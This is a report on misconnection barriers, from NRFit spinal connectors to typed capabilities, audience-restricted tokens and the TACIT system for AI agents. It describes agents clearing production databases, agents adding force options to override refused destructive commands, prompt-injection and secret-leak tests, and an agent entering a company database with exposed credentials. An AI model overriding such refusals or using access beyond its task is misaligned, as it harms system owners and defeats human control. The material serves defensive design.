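*Multicentre clinical simulation evaluation of the ISO 80369-6 neuraxial non-Luer connector* (Cook, Wilkes and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of the draft design in which 38 doctors and 17 nurses carried out 198 simulated procedures on manikins, including spinal anaesthesia, spinal chemotherapy and placing epidural tubes. The connectors joined easily and did not leak. All participants were willing to use them for spinal anaesthesia, but only 78% were willing to use them to place an epidural and give an injection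 through it. Most complaints were about the devices attached to the connectors.

The participants then tried to join the new connectors to the wrong ones, sometimes pushing harder than anyone would at a bedside. Most attempts failed, and Cook and colleagues judged that nearly all the successful connections carried little risk. The exception was the slip version of the new connector, which could enter a Luer socket if someone held it at an angle. Someone could then empty a syringe meant for the spine into a vein. The designers changed the permitted dimensions to reduce this risk before ISO published the standard.

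### The NHS changeover, 2009 to 2025

The British National Health Service (NHS) set out to replace Luer connectors on spinal equipment long before this design existed. A vincristine death in 2001 led to a major investigation, and in 2002 the Department of Health urged manufacturers to develop a non-Luer fitting for spinal injections. In November 2009 the National Patient Safety Agency, then responsible for NHS safety alerts, told hospitals to change over. *Non-Luer connectors* (Cook, 2012) gives the targets as April 2012 for single spinal injections and April 2013 for all spinal, epidural and nerve-block procedures.

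Hospitals missed both targets, partly because nobody had settled on a single connector design. Clinical Services Journal's *Replacements for Luer connectors are being introduced* counted about 12 new designs coming into the NHS, none of them tested on patients. The British anaesthetists' association supported the change but wanted one connector. With a dozen, a hospital could have the same kind of problem as the rescuers at Ramstein. It could buy a needle from one supplier and a syringe from another, then find at the bedside that they did not fit.

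Cook wrote in 2012 that manufacturers had made considerable progress, but some equipment was still missing and hardly anyone had evaluated the new connectors independently. *Small-bore Connectors* criticised the British decision to start before the international standard was ready. California had also passed a law against interchangeable connectors in 2009. When it became clear that the standard would be late, the state postponed its deadlines to January 2016.

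One argument for starting early was that vincristine could kill patients during the wait. By February 2014, when the NHS issued another alert about spinal chemotherapy, hospitals could buy a complete range of equipment with an interim connector called Surety. NHS England (2019) lists seven suppliers for that range and only partial ranges for two rival designs. It warned that regulators could take a hospital's failure to change into account if a patient came to harm.

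The interim connector did not comply with the 2016 standard, and NHS Improvement (2017) announced that its manufacture and import into the UK would stop in December 2017. At that point the first NRFit products covered only the most common spinal procedures, and products for the rest were due by April 2018. Hospitals that had followed the earlier alerts therefore had to change connectors again, with a gap in supply between the two systems. NHS Improvement acknowledged that this gap created its own risks.

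The full range did not arrive in 2018. NHS England's *Transition to NRFit™ connectors for intrathecal and epidural procedures* (2024) attributes the delay to missing devices and a fragile supply chain. By January 2024, NHS England had been assured that a complete range was available, and it told every hospital to finish the change by 31 January 2025, more than 15 years after the first instruction to change. Many hospitals had still not changed completely.

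The needle, syringe, filter, tubing and pump set for an epidural all have to fit together, so a hospital cannot easily change one part at a time, and one missing item can hold up the rest. Companies that sell prefilled syringes have to change as well. NHS England told each hospital to set up a working group, find every place where it kept the old devices, revise its ordering codes and retrain its staff.

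Even the final deadline had exceptions. On the day it expired, NHS England's *National Patient Safety Alert* allowed hospitals to declare themselves compliant while still using Luer for some procedures. A hospital could do so only if it had made every effort to find NRFit products, and either no suitable product existed or a national professional body had found the alternative unsuitable. The hospital must then record the procedure as a risk, review it every year and get approval from a committee that reports to its board.

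The clearest example is the caudal block in children, in which an anaesthetist injects local anaesthetic into the epidural space from the base of the spine. About 20,000 British children have one each year. APAGBI's *The use of NRFit™ needles for caudal anaesthesia*, a statement by British and Irish specialists in children's anaesthesia, cites a 2021 survey in which 88% of practitioners used a soft plastic tube that slides in over a needle. No manufacturer made this tube with an NRFit connector. The only NRFit products for caudal blocks were rigid needles, which may be more likely to puncture the membrane around the spinal fluid.

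APAGBI therefore supported anaesthetists who kept the Luer version. Instead of switching connectors, it suggested pausing before the injection, drawing up the anaesthetic immediately beforehand, and throwing away whatever was left. These precautions are sensible, but they depend on people remembering them. The specialists accepted a small chance of a misconnection because changing technique might have harmed more children, which seems reasonable on the evidence they had.

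Other countries have moved to NRFit at different speeds. All Japanese hospitals began switching in October 2019. In the United States, NursingCenter reported in 2020 that only certain states required it, and Feldman wrote a year later that the new standards were not yet widely adopted.

### Evidence that the connectors work

No controlled study appears to have measured whether NRFit reduces wrong-route errors, and no before-and-after comparison of those errors seems to exist for Britain or Japan. The case for NRFit rests on bench tests, simulations, clinicians' opinions and the fact that parts of different shapes do not join.

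The bench tests are the strongest of these, and they also show that incompatibility needs checking. *Small-bore Connectors* reports that Cook and colleagues found that two early designs could still connect with Luer equipment. In *Simulated evaluation of a non-Luer safety connector system*, Onia, Kassler-Taub and colleagues (2012) asked 49 clinicians to try another early system on an artificial back. Almost all (98%) agreed that it prevented or reduced the risk of attaching an ordinary syringe to the new spinal needle, but only 63% thought the same about attaching the new spinal syringe to an intravenous line.

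The draft NRFit slip connector could enter a Luer socket in this same direction, probably because a narrow cone can enter a wide socket more easily than a wide cone can enter a narrow one. Errors in this direction are less often fatal than injecting vincristine into the spine, but they made up 55 of the 130 cases in the review by Viscusi and colleagues.

Block and colleagues describe a trial of an early epidural system called CorrectInject at four American hospitals in 2009 and 2010. Most of the patients were women in labour. After 202 uses, nearly all the clinicians felt that the system protected against errors in both directions, and staff found it easier to use as they gained experience. But the researchers collected opinions and did not count misconnections, and the manufacturer had given their hospital department a grant to take part. Even with the old connectors, 202 uses would probably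 have produced no misconnections.

Japan has data from before and after the change, but on a different problem: epidural lines coming apart at the connector. *Accidental epidural catheter removal rates and strength required for disconnection* (Ishida, Homma and colleagues, 2022) covers 920 patients at one hospital that adopted NRFit in March 2020, where staff had noticed more of these disconnections. They happened to 1.9% of patients with the old connector and 5.5% with the new one. The rate fell to 0.3% after staff began taping the joint.

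When Ishida and colleagues compared similar patients, the difference between the old and new connectors was no longer statistically significant. In the laboratory, both came apart at a pull of about 12 newtons, roughly the weight of 1.2 kilograms. They concluded that the rate did not change, but the two groups had only 17 such disconnections in total, so the study could have missed a real increase. Taping the joint was still sensible, because the hospital had to solve the problem whether or not the new system had caused it.

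Viscusi and colleagues acknowledge that misconnections are so rare that measuring the effect of any particular device may be impossible. Suppose one epidural injection in 100,000 went into the wrong line and a new connector halved that rate. A study would need nearly five million injections before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The NHS alert also provides no good baseline. NHS England did not fully search its incident records in 2024 because the danger was already well known. It quoted a few recent reports of errors, including a muscle relaxant given through an epidural line and the wrong drugs given to two patients through their epidural lines. These reports show that errors continued, but the quoted extracts do not identify the connectors involved.

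Researchers can still estimate a connector's maximum benefit by counting how many past errors were misconnections. The anaesthetist Santosh Patel and a colleague collected 28 cases in which potassium chloride went into the spine and found that half would have happened even with NRFit connectors. *In response* (Viscusi, Hugo and colleagues, 2021), a reply to a letter from Patel, emphasises the other half. It calls the connectors a "foolproof" solution that "cannot be defeated by human error" and could halve deaths from intravenous drug errors.

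That claim is too strong. Their only support for the 50% figure is Patel's series, which covers 28 errors with one drug, and half the errors may not account for half the deaths. The series does support the more modest conclusion that the connectors could have prevented some very serious injuries. People had also defeated a connector in Block's trial, more than ten years before the letter.

### How the barriers fail

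Staff in that trial twice replaced the safety connector with an ordinary Luer fitting. In one case the connector was missing when the patient reached the operating theatre. In the other, the patient urgently needed a dose and the only syringe ready for use had a Luer fitting. Both were emergencies, and the staff may well have done the right thing for the patient. But afterwards the epidural line would accept any Luer syringe. A hospital can make this less likely by stocking the right syringes in every room, because staff made both replacements when they lacked a part.

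The same system also relied on a clinician to attach a separate adapter that made ordinary infusion tubing incompatible with lines into veins. Until the clinician attached it, the tubing could still connect to those lines. Block and colleagues suggest moulding the adapter into the tubing at the factory, so that the protection does not depend on the clinician whose mistakes it is meant to prevent.

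A barrier can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. Hospitals pipe oxygen and other gases to outlets in the wall or ceiling, and a patient who receives the wrong gas can die. In the Japanese pin-index system, each hose has two or three pins that must match the holes in its outlet. The oxygen pins are 180 degrees apart, and the nitrous oxide pins are 135 degrees apart. The system had been on sale since 1983, and people considered it foolproof.

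*Failure of a "foolproof" pin-index medical pipeline system* (Ishimura, Ikuta and Yamamoto, 2016) reports that an anaesthetist found an oxygen outlet that would accept hoses for other gases during a morning equipment check. In this product, the metal base behind every outlet had holes for several gases, and only a plastic cover, the pin guide, restricted the outlet to one. The guide on the oxygen outlet was missing. The operating room was only eight months old, nobody had noticed the loss, and nobody ever found the part.

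The manufacturer's engineers then pulled the guides off other sockets. This took a median force of 29.4 newtons, about the weight of three kilograms. Only three plastic ridges, each 0.3 millimetres high, held each guide in place. The product had passed its official tests, in which a machine connected and disconnected a hose 10,000 times and the manufacturer tried the hose for each wrong gas. Those tests showed that the wrong hose would not connect to an intact outlet, but they did not cover outlets whose guide had come off.

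Ishimura and colleagues say that colours, signs and the order of the sockets would probably have kept an anaesthetist from using the wrong hose, but that a less experienced person might have made the connection. In response, the manufacturer added ridges to hold the guide more firmly and removed the extra holes from the metal base. Removing the holes is the better change, because an outlet that loses its guide will still accept only the right hose.

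Some errors happen at a joint the new connector does not cover. Block and colleagues describe a patient who died after someone mistook a bag of epidural solution for an antibiotic and ran it into her vein. The bag fitted her intravenous tubing, and she had no epidural at the time, so a special connector on an epidural line could not have helped. They suggest keeping epidural solutions in containers of their own, which would extend the incompatibility from the patient's end of the tubing to the drug's.

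The categories in the standard are also broad. All lines into veins still use Luer, so a drug meant for a large central vein can be connected to a line in a small arm vein. NRFit covers the epidural space, the spinal fluid and nerve blocks, so a syringe meant for one fits the others. Viscusi and colleagues mention ten nerve-block injections on the wrong side of the body, which no connector can prevent because the equipment is the same for both sides. Designers could create more shapes, but hospitals would have to stock more parts, and any of them might be missing in an emergency.

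Finally, a connector cannot stop someone from filling the right syringe with the wrong drug. *Refractory Status Epilepticus Following Erroneous Intrathecal Injection of Tranexamic Acid* (Yousfi, Nobile and colleagues, October 2026) describes a 32-year-old man in Belgium who was due to have spinal anaesthesia for an operation on a leg vein. About ten minutes after the injection, he had severe back pain, followed by cramps and seizures. Staff then found an empty ampoule of tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, beside an unopened ampoule of the anaesthetic. He survived but still has trouble with memory and concentration, and he gave up music and a training place as a cook.

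Whoever prepared that injection had chosen the wrong drug but intended it for the spine, so an NRFit syringe would still have fitted the NRFit needle. Yousfi and colleagues attribute more than 90% of the reported spinal injections of tranexamic acid to confusion between similar-looking containers, and put the death rate at 36% to 50%. They recommend NRFit for every hospital, but to prevent this error they rely on storing the two drugs apart, redesigning the containers, labelling syringes, and having a second person check the drug before it is injected into the spine.

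## Capabilities and types that tie an action to its target

A plain-text name in software works much like a universal Luer fitting, because a program that accepts one file name or database address will usually accept any other. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a problem this caused in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story nearly true, with some inessential details changed.

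Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics for the company on which language features people used, and wrote them to a file called STAT in SYSX. To allow this, the engineers gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in its home directory.

That directory also held BILL, the company's billing records. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system allowed this because of the licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

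Hardy looks for faulty code and finds none. The compiler could have refused any name in SYSX, but some people had good reasons to send output there, and the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code. It could have refused only the name BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to add each new one to the list of refused names. The output code was correct until the engineers granted the licence for an unrelated purpose.

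Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with permissions from two sources. It needed its own licence to write the statistics and the customer's permission to write the debugging output. But a request to open a file contained only the file's name, so the compiler could not specify which permission to use. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two. Some applications soon needed more than two permissions, and some permissions had nothing to do with files. The rules for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s when Hardy last wrote them down.

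He traces the trouble to separating the choice of file from the permission to write to it. The customer supplied the file's name and the permission came from the licence, but nothing checked that the two belonged together. Many agent tools work the same way, including the delete tool whose one credential worked for both production and its test copy.

### Ambient authority and object capabilities

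*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for permission that a program exercises without selecting it. On Unix systems, for example, a program asks for a file by name, and the system checks the user account's permissions to decide whether to allow the request. The program doesn't specify which permission it is using, so it cannot reserve one permission for one job.

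It would help if the compiler held one key for its own files and accepted another from the customer for the debugging output. But Miller and colleagues point out that a program that tries every key until one works, as a person with a full key ring might, can be confused in the same way as Hardy's compiler. The same is true of an agent that tries whatever credentials it finds.

A capability points to one object and records what a computation may do with it, so the program doesn't need a separate name for the object. Two computer scientists at MIT described the idea in 1966. Each computation has a list of capabilities, and a program refers to an object by its position in that list, so it cannot refer to an object that is not listed.

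Hardy already thought capabilities were tidy, but losing the billing records convinced him that they were necessary. In his capability version, the compiler holds a capability for STAT, and the customer gives the compiler a capability for an output file instead of typing a name. A customer who knows the name BILL but has no capability for that file cannot pass it as the output file, so the compiler needs no list of forbidden names.

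Miller and colleagues defend a form of capability called the object capability, which is an ordinary reference inside a program, much like a variable that refers to an object. Programs can pass these references on only along existing connections, so Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if she already has references to both. An engineer can therefore trace the references and work out everything a program could ever reach.

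The owner can also withdraw access. An agent gets a reference to a go-between that forwards its requests to a database, rather than a direct reference to the database. When the job is over, the owner tells the go-between to stop forwarding. This also cuts off any other program to which the agent passed the reference.

Hardy, whose company developed a capability-based operating system, reports that such systems were usually smaller than conventional ones because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. But he says that adding capabilities to a conventional system sometimes brought more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. Anyone building agent tools today has to add capabilities to conventional systems, because the underlying databases and file systems still accept plain names.

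Capabilities also don't stop a program from choosing the wrong target among those it is allowed to reach. Miller and colleagues say that removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confused deputies but does not guarantee it. An agent with references to both the production database and its test copy could still clear production by mistake.

### A migration tool with two kinds of database

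Types can prevent some of these remaining errors. A type is a category, such as number or text, that a programming language assigns to a value and that determines which operations accept it. With a typed capability, a compiler checks the kind of resource before the program runs, so the program cannot use a reference to one kind where another is required.

One example is the tool involved in the July 2026 database reset, recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). A simplified version takes two addresses, one for the main database and one for the disposable database that it clears.

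```
plan_migration(main: Text, scratch: Text):
    clear(scratch)
    replay all past changes on scratch
    compare scratch with main

plan_migration("db/production", "db/scratch")   # intended
plan_migration("db/scratch", "db/production")   # clears production
```

Both arguments are plain text, so the second call is as valid as the first. Prisma's *About the shadow database* warns developers using version 7 of the real tool not to give the two settings the same value, because this might delete all their data. That is a warning in this report's sense, and it does not cover the swap above, in which the two values differ.

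In a safer design, the disposable database has its own type, and the only way to get a value of that type is to call a function that creates a new database.

```
open_database(address: Text) -> Database
create_scratch() -> ScratchDatabase     # always new and empty

clear(target: ScratchDatabase)
plan_migration(main: Database, scratch: ScratchDatabase)

prod = open_database("db/production")
temp = create_scratch()

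plan_migration(prod, temp)              # compiles
plan_migration(temp, prod)              # does not compile
plan_migration(prod, prod)              # does not compile
plan_migration(prod, "db/production")   # does not compile
```

The swapped call now fails before anything runs, because `prod` is a `Database` and the second argument must be a `ScratchDatabase`. The same rule blocks passing production as both arguments or passing its address as text. The `clear` function has the same restriction, so nobody can bypass `plan_migration` and clear production directly. This makes the design a forcing function, as long as the agent has no other route to production.

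`create_scratch` must take no address, because if it accepted one, the agent could supply the wrong address there. `ScratchAddress` must also be a separate type, not just another name for text. Many languages let a programmer define it as a synonym for text, which makes the code easier to read but still accepts any text, just as two hospital connectors with different labels but the same shape can still be mixed up.

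One error is still possible because some cloud hosts do not let programs create databases. According to Prisma's documentation, the tool normally creates and deletes the disposable database itself, but on these hosts a developer has to set one up by hand and tell the tool where it is. The redesigned tool would need another function for this.

```
register_scratch(address: Text) -> ScratchDatabase

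temp = register_scratch("db/production")   # compiles
plan_migration(prod, temp)                 # compiles, clears production
```

Every type in this program is correct, but the text passed to `register_scratch` contains a false statement, and a compiler cannot check what the database at that address contains. The AI Incident Database describes a similar case from 13 July 2026. Software engineer Bruno Lemos reported asking an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for sample data for local testing. The agent ran the project's tests and then a clean-up step that emptied the production database's user table. The project's setting for the test database contained the production address. A separate type for test databases would not have helped, because the program would have built a value of that type from the same setting.

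`register_scratch` could catch many such errors by refusing any database that already contains tables, unless an earlier run left a mark showing that the tool created them. This check is weaker than the type rule because it happens at run time and depends on the state of the database. For example, it would accept an empty database that somebody was about to put into service.

Types also distinguish only between kinds of things. If the tool served two customers, both live databases would have the type `Database`, and a program could change one when the developer meant the other. A designer could create a separate type for each customer, but the number of types would grow with the number of customers. It is simpler to use capabilities and give the agent a reference to only one of the databases. The type still restricts which kind of database an operation accepts, while the references restrict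 which databases the agent can use.

### Removing the dangerous argument

Madden (2026), who leads Prisma's development, describes a more drastic remedy in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. Version 8 of the tool has no disposable database. It plans a migration by comparing two written descriptions of the database's structure, without connecting to any database, so the developer has no second address to get wrong. Prisma also removed the command that reset a database completely.

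Madden argues that warnings fail with agents partly because of how tools report errors. When an older tool refused a destructive command, the error message often included the option that would force it through, and an agent trying to get the command to succeed would add that option. When an earlier release of Prisma detected an agent, it refused to run its most destructive commands until a human consented. Madden considers this insufficient and wants a system in which nobody can start the catastrophic action.

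Version 8 also stores a marker in each database recording its schema version. Each migration names the schema version it starts from and refuses to run on a database with any other. Madden says this stops a migration when a setting or an address points to the wrong database. It often will, but the marker identifies a schema version, not a particular database. If production and its test copy are at the same version, as a good test copy often is, the migration would pass the check on either.

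These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and Madden offers no measurements. He does acknowledge the main gap: no tool can stop a program holding the production keys from connecting directly and running any command. Prisma plans a service that would run migrations remotely, so the agent would never need those keys.

### What an agent writes in TACIT

Applying typed capabilities to everything an agent does requires a compiler between the agent and its tools. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, built such a system, called TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities in Types), at the Swiss university EPFL. The agent writes a short program in Scala 3 and sends it as the argument of one tool, rather than calling a separate tool for each step. TACIT runs the program only if the compiler accepts it.

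Odersky and colleagues explain the design with an example in which an agent has to compare confidential contracts and summarise what has changed. Someone prepares an environment with two capabilities, one for the database of contracts and one for the file that will hold the summary. The agent's program can write only to that file because it has no reference to any other. This would prevent the agent from writing to the wrong file, provided that whoever prepared the environment chose the right one.

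The contracts raise a harder problem, because the agent must be able to work with confidential text without revealing it. An ordinary type records what kind of value something is, and Scala's capture checking adds which capabilities the value can use. For example, the type of a function that writes to a file includes the file's capability. A function whose type lists no capabilities is pure, meaning it can compute a result but cannot write to a file, send a message or have any other effect.

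TACIT puts confidential text in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent can transform the contents, but only by supplying a pure function, and the result stays wrapped. In simplified form:

```
secret = readClassified("contract.txt")

secret.map(text => text.toUpperCase)     # compiles
secret.map(text => report.write(text))   # does not compile
```

The second function uses the capability `report`, so it is not pure and the compiler rejects it. If the agent prints a wrapped value, the user sees the contents on a separate channel, and the agent receives only asterisks. To summarise a contract, the program can pass the wrapped text to a second, trusted language model, which returns a wrapped summary.

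Capture checking also limits how long a capability lasts. A program that needs files requests a directory and receives a capability that works only inside one block of code. The compiler rejects code that would carry the capability out of the block, for instance by returning a list of open files.

An agent could otherwise bypass these rules by writing code that hides a capability from the compiler. TACIT prevents this by compiling the agent's programs in a restricted mode that excludes features such as forcing a value into a different type. Any program the compiler accepts therefore follows the rules on every input, without needing a runtime monitor.

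An error in the compiler or in TACIT's own library could break the guarantee. Machine-checked proofs exist for the basic version of capture checking, but Odersky and colleagues say the restricted mode still needs its own argument. They also exclude hidden signals from the guarantee, such as a program revealing a secret through its running time.

### Attacks, tasks and results

To test the wrapper, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a sample software project with a directory of secrets, including API keys and confidential documents. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads. Some injections posed as system messages or claimed that the secrets were only test data. In another 11 trials, which had no injections, the user asked for the secrets, either openly or by pretending to be someone with a right to them. Each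 agent went through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them as ordinary text. The table gives the share of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output.

| Model | Trials | Secrets wrapped | Secrets as plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with injections | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with injections | 100% | 97.5% |
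| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |

Without the wrapper, Sonnet revealed secrets in two of the 11 malicious trials and MiniMax in eight. With the wrapper, neither revealed any. Eleven trials are too few to estimate how often a model complies with such requests, but the evidence for the wrapper isn't limited to the trials, because the compiler rejects this kind of leak by design. The trials mainly show that the design has no obvious flaw.

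The wrapper did not make the agents less useful. On the ordinary tasks, Sonnet gave correct answers in 99.2% of trials with wrapped secrets and 83.3% with plain text. MiniMax gave correct answers in 90.0% with wrapped secrets and 88.3% with plain text. Odersky and colleagues suspect their set-up exaggerates Sonnet's gain. With plain text, Sonnet often ran out of time or turns, and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection instead of finishing the task.

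They also ran AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests in which agents handle banking, office work, Slack messages and travel. Only one of 1,926 attacks across two other models succeeded. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews in which the attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel, and AgentDojo counted that mention as a success for the attacker.

TACIT's effect on task completion is harder to judge. Odersky and colleagues compare it with CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks data while a program runs, and call the two comparable. With the model o4-mini-high, though, the agent completed 52.9% of the office tasks under TACIT and 81.4% under CaMeL. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed 64.3% of the travel tasks under TACIT and 1.4% under CaMeL. The comparison does not include an agent with ordinary tools and no defence.

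Two other benchmarks do have that baseline. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models each scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when writing Scala than when making ordinary tool calls. Odersky and colleagues credit the clearer format of the results and the compiler's error messages. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of about five problems.

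These tests measured whether secrets leaked, whether an attacker could redirect the agent, and whether the agent finished its work, but none measured wrong-target actions. Odersky and colleagues say that TACIT does not aim to prevent the model's own logical errors, so an agent may do something permitted but wrong.

The compiler still cannot catch a wrong target that is passed as plain text. The banking tool's function for sending money takes the recipient as text, so a payment to the wrong person compiles. The airline's function for cancelling a reservation takes the reservation number as text. Even TACIT's function for requesting access to a directory takes the path as text from the agent's own program. Once the program has the capability, TACIT blocks any path outside that directory, but the compiler cannot check whether the agent requested the right directory.

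A designer could narrow these gaps as in the migration tool. The bank could have a `Payee` type that a program can obtain only from the customer's saved payees, which would rule out account numbers copied from an email. The agent could still pick the wrong saved payee. TACIT is good evidence that agents can work under strict type rules with little loss in task performance, but nobody has yet measured how many wrong-target actions such types would prevent.

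### A schema is not a type barrier

Most agents call tools in JSON, a text format for named values. Each tool comes with a schema that lists its arguments and the form each must take. Most schemas check only that form, so they don't act as the type barriers described above, even though they use words like "type" and "string". A schema may require the argument `database` to be text, or to look like a database address, and the production address passes both checks. A more careful name for the argument does not help either, as Prisma's `shadowDatabaseUrl` option showed.

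*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) makes the same distinction. A schema can guide a model in choosing an action, but it is not "an unforgeable authority token". Anyone can write text that fits a schema, so a type barrier depends on limiting who can produce a value that passes the check, as when only `create_scratch` can produce a `ScratchDatabase`.

A schema can also list the exact values it allows, which restricts the set of permitted targets, P. If the list contains only the test copy and the server enforces it, an agent cannot use the tool on production. But if the agent needs both databases and both are on the list, the schema will accept either one, even where the other was intended.

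A server can also imitate types without using a typed language. When the agent asks for a disposable database, the server creates one, gives it a random identifier, and records it in a table of disposable databases. The tool for clearing a database accepts an identifier only if it appears in that table. The agent still sends the identifier as plain text, but the tool rejects the production database's identifier because it isn't in the table. The server should also tie each identifier to one job, because an agent could copy another job's identifier from a log.

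Zhang's Agent libOS, a software layer that runs agents, uses capabilities that name particular resources, such as a file path or a Git repository. The system checks these capabilities just before code touches the resource. In Zhang's own tests, it had no unauthorised effects and no mistaken refusals, each out of 119. He does not claim that the system would contain a program that escapes it, or that it could reverse an action in the outside world.

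Checking at that point lets the system look at the current state of the resource, which a compiler can't do. But if an agent's script has ten steps and the system refuses the seventh, the first six have already taken effect.

In *LACUNA*, a follow-up from the TACIT group, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with a program that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns the wrong type of result. A language that checks types as the program runs would change the balance before finding the error. Their compiler rejects the whole program, so the balance stays at 100. For a destructive job, it would be sensible to use a compiler to rule out the wrong kind of target and a run-time check to confirm the facts about the particular target.

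### Agents write text

No type system can stop an agent from writing the production address, but in TACIT the agent's program has no effect until the compiler accepts it. If the agent writes the name of a variable that its program does not have, the compiler reports an unknown name. If it writes an address in quotation marks, the address is just a string, and functions that require a capability do not accept strings. A prompt injection can change what the agent writes, but it cannot add a capability to the environment in which the program runs.

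On τ²-bench, models could usually write such programs, even though capture checking is an experimental feature with few public examples to learn from. Depending on the model and the task, between 0.3% and 7.9% of the programs needed another attempt, and those usually compiled after one or two more. Many of the errors were unrelated to safety. For instance, agents often forgot that a dollar sign has a special meaning in some Scala strings.

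Rejections were more common in LACUNA, in which a running program can request more code from the model. On a benchmark of research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of what the model wrote. On τ²-bench, the agent solved 76.0% of 392 tasks, about as many as an agent with ordinary tools. Zhao and colleagues also had to separate two kinds of check. Ordinary types govern the shape of an action, such as whether it returns a number, but only capture checking limits what it may affect.

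The restriction also takes engineering work. TACIT's shared library is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and the typed versions of the airline and shop tools took a few hundred lines each. Odersky and colleagues say the typed versions are similar in size to the schemas they replace.

Text becomes dangerous again wherever a function turns it into access to a system, as `register_scratch` does and as any function that runs another program does. TACIT can limit an agent to a list of approved commands, but once a command starts, the compiler has no control over what it does. If the list includes a database client, the agent can put the production address in the client's arguments. Odersky and colleagues recommend approving only narrow commands and adding a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. An agent that keeps an ordinary shell alongside TACIT can also bypass the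 compiler.

When a program fails to compile, the agent reads the error and tries again, which is useful if the error is a missing dollar sign but can be risky if the compiler rejected `prod` because it expected a `ScratchDatabase`. To get the program to compile, the agent could search for a function that returns a `ScratchDatabase`, find `register_scratch`, and pass it the production address, much as Madden describes agents adding the option that forces a command through. The agent's programs should therefore have access to `create_scratch` but not `register_scratch`, and a person should register any existing database before the agent starts work.

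## Credentials and networks that reach only one system

Most agents reach other systems as ordinary scripts do, by sending a request and a credential over a network. The receiving system then accepts or rejects the request. A barrier at that point works whatever language the agent writes in, but it can only be as precise as the credential.

The most common credential is an API key, a long random string that a service issues to a customer. The customer's software sends the key with each request. As with a Luer connector, nothing in an ordinary key limits it to the job it was created for. The service accepts it for every operation open to the owner's account, from anyone who has a copy.

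An agent can use its own key on the wrong system, or use a key that nobody meant it to have. Most remedies address only one of these two weaknesses.

### Separate accounts for test and production

In the database example at the start, one credential worked on both production and its test copy. An administrator can instead create an account that exists only on the test server and give the agent only that account's password. If the agent uses the production address, the production server rejects the login before reading any command, so the administrator doesn't have to predict which commands would do damage.

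This separation is easy to lose because people make test copies from production. Some ways of copying a database server replace the copy's accounts with production's, so each refresh deletes the agent's account. An administrator tired of recreating the account may add it to production so that each new copy includes it, but then the agent can log in to both systems with the same password.

An agent that works with a dozen services needs a dozen accounts, and somebody has to store their passwords where the agent's software can read them. Many companies prefer short-lived tokens that software requests when it needs them.

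### Tokens that only one server accepts

OAuth is a standard for giving a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. The program requests a token from an authorization server and presents it to the resource server, which holds the data. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, warns that such a token is often a general-purpose credential, because any resource server able to validate it might accept it. If production and the test copy trust the same authorization server, a token meant for one may also work on the other.

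Audience restriction is a rule that a credential is valid only at the one system named in it. An extension to OAuth called RFC 8707 lets the client name that system in a parameter called `resource`. In simplified form:

```
client asks for a token:
    resource = https://test-db.example.com

authorization server returns a signed token:
    audience = https://test-db.example.com
    expires  = 14:30
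```

If the agent's software sends this token to production, the production server rejects it because its audience doesn't match the server's address, even though the signature is genuine. This protection depends on the production server, the system at risk, checking the audience. If it skips the check, it accepts the test token.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has adopted this rule. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and the client is the application that runs the agent. The June 2025 specification requires clients to include the `resource` parameter in both authorization and token requests, and to identify the server by one standard form of its address (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The current revision keeps the parameter mandatory and requires servers to check that each token was issued specifically for them (Model Context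 Protocol, 2026).

The requirement does not guarantee a restricted token, because a client must send the parameter even to an authorization server that does not support it, and that server may return an unrestricted token. Support for authorization is also optional, and WorkOS (2026) reports that many implementations still omit both the parameter and the server's check. Tools that run on the agent's own machine usually get their credentials differently. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, they should take them from the environment, which typically means settings stored on that machine.

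Even a perfect implementation restricts only the connection between the client and the MCP server. If one MCP server offers a delete tool for both databases, the agent's token correctly names that server, but the server then uses its own credential to connect to whichever database the agent named in the call. The production database never receives the agent's token. It would be safer to run two MCP servers at different addresses, each with an account on just one of the databases, and connect the agent to only one server.

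If the agent can set the value of `resource`, and the authorization server will issue this agent a production token, the agent can obtain a valid token for the wrong system.

### Tokens that only one holder can use

Audience restriction does not help when an agent finds a production token, because production is that token's intended audience. Holder-bound tokens address this case because they work only for the client that requested them.

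In one OAuth method, the client generates a private and public key pair. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With every request, the client uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the time, the type of request and the address. The resource server checks that the signature matches the fingerprint. Someone who copies only the token cannot produce the signature.

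When Claude Mythos 5 got into a security company's database, it used credentials that the company's scanner had exposed. Holder-bound tokens might have stopped it, unless the scanner had also exposed the private key they require. A company can reduce that risk by keeping the key in a separate chip or program that signs requests but never reveals the key. But an agent with a shell on the same machine may be able to get that program to sign its requests, which makes the program a confused deputy.

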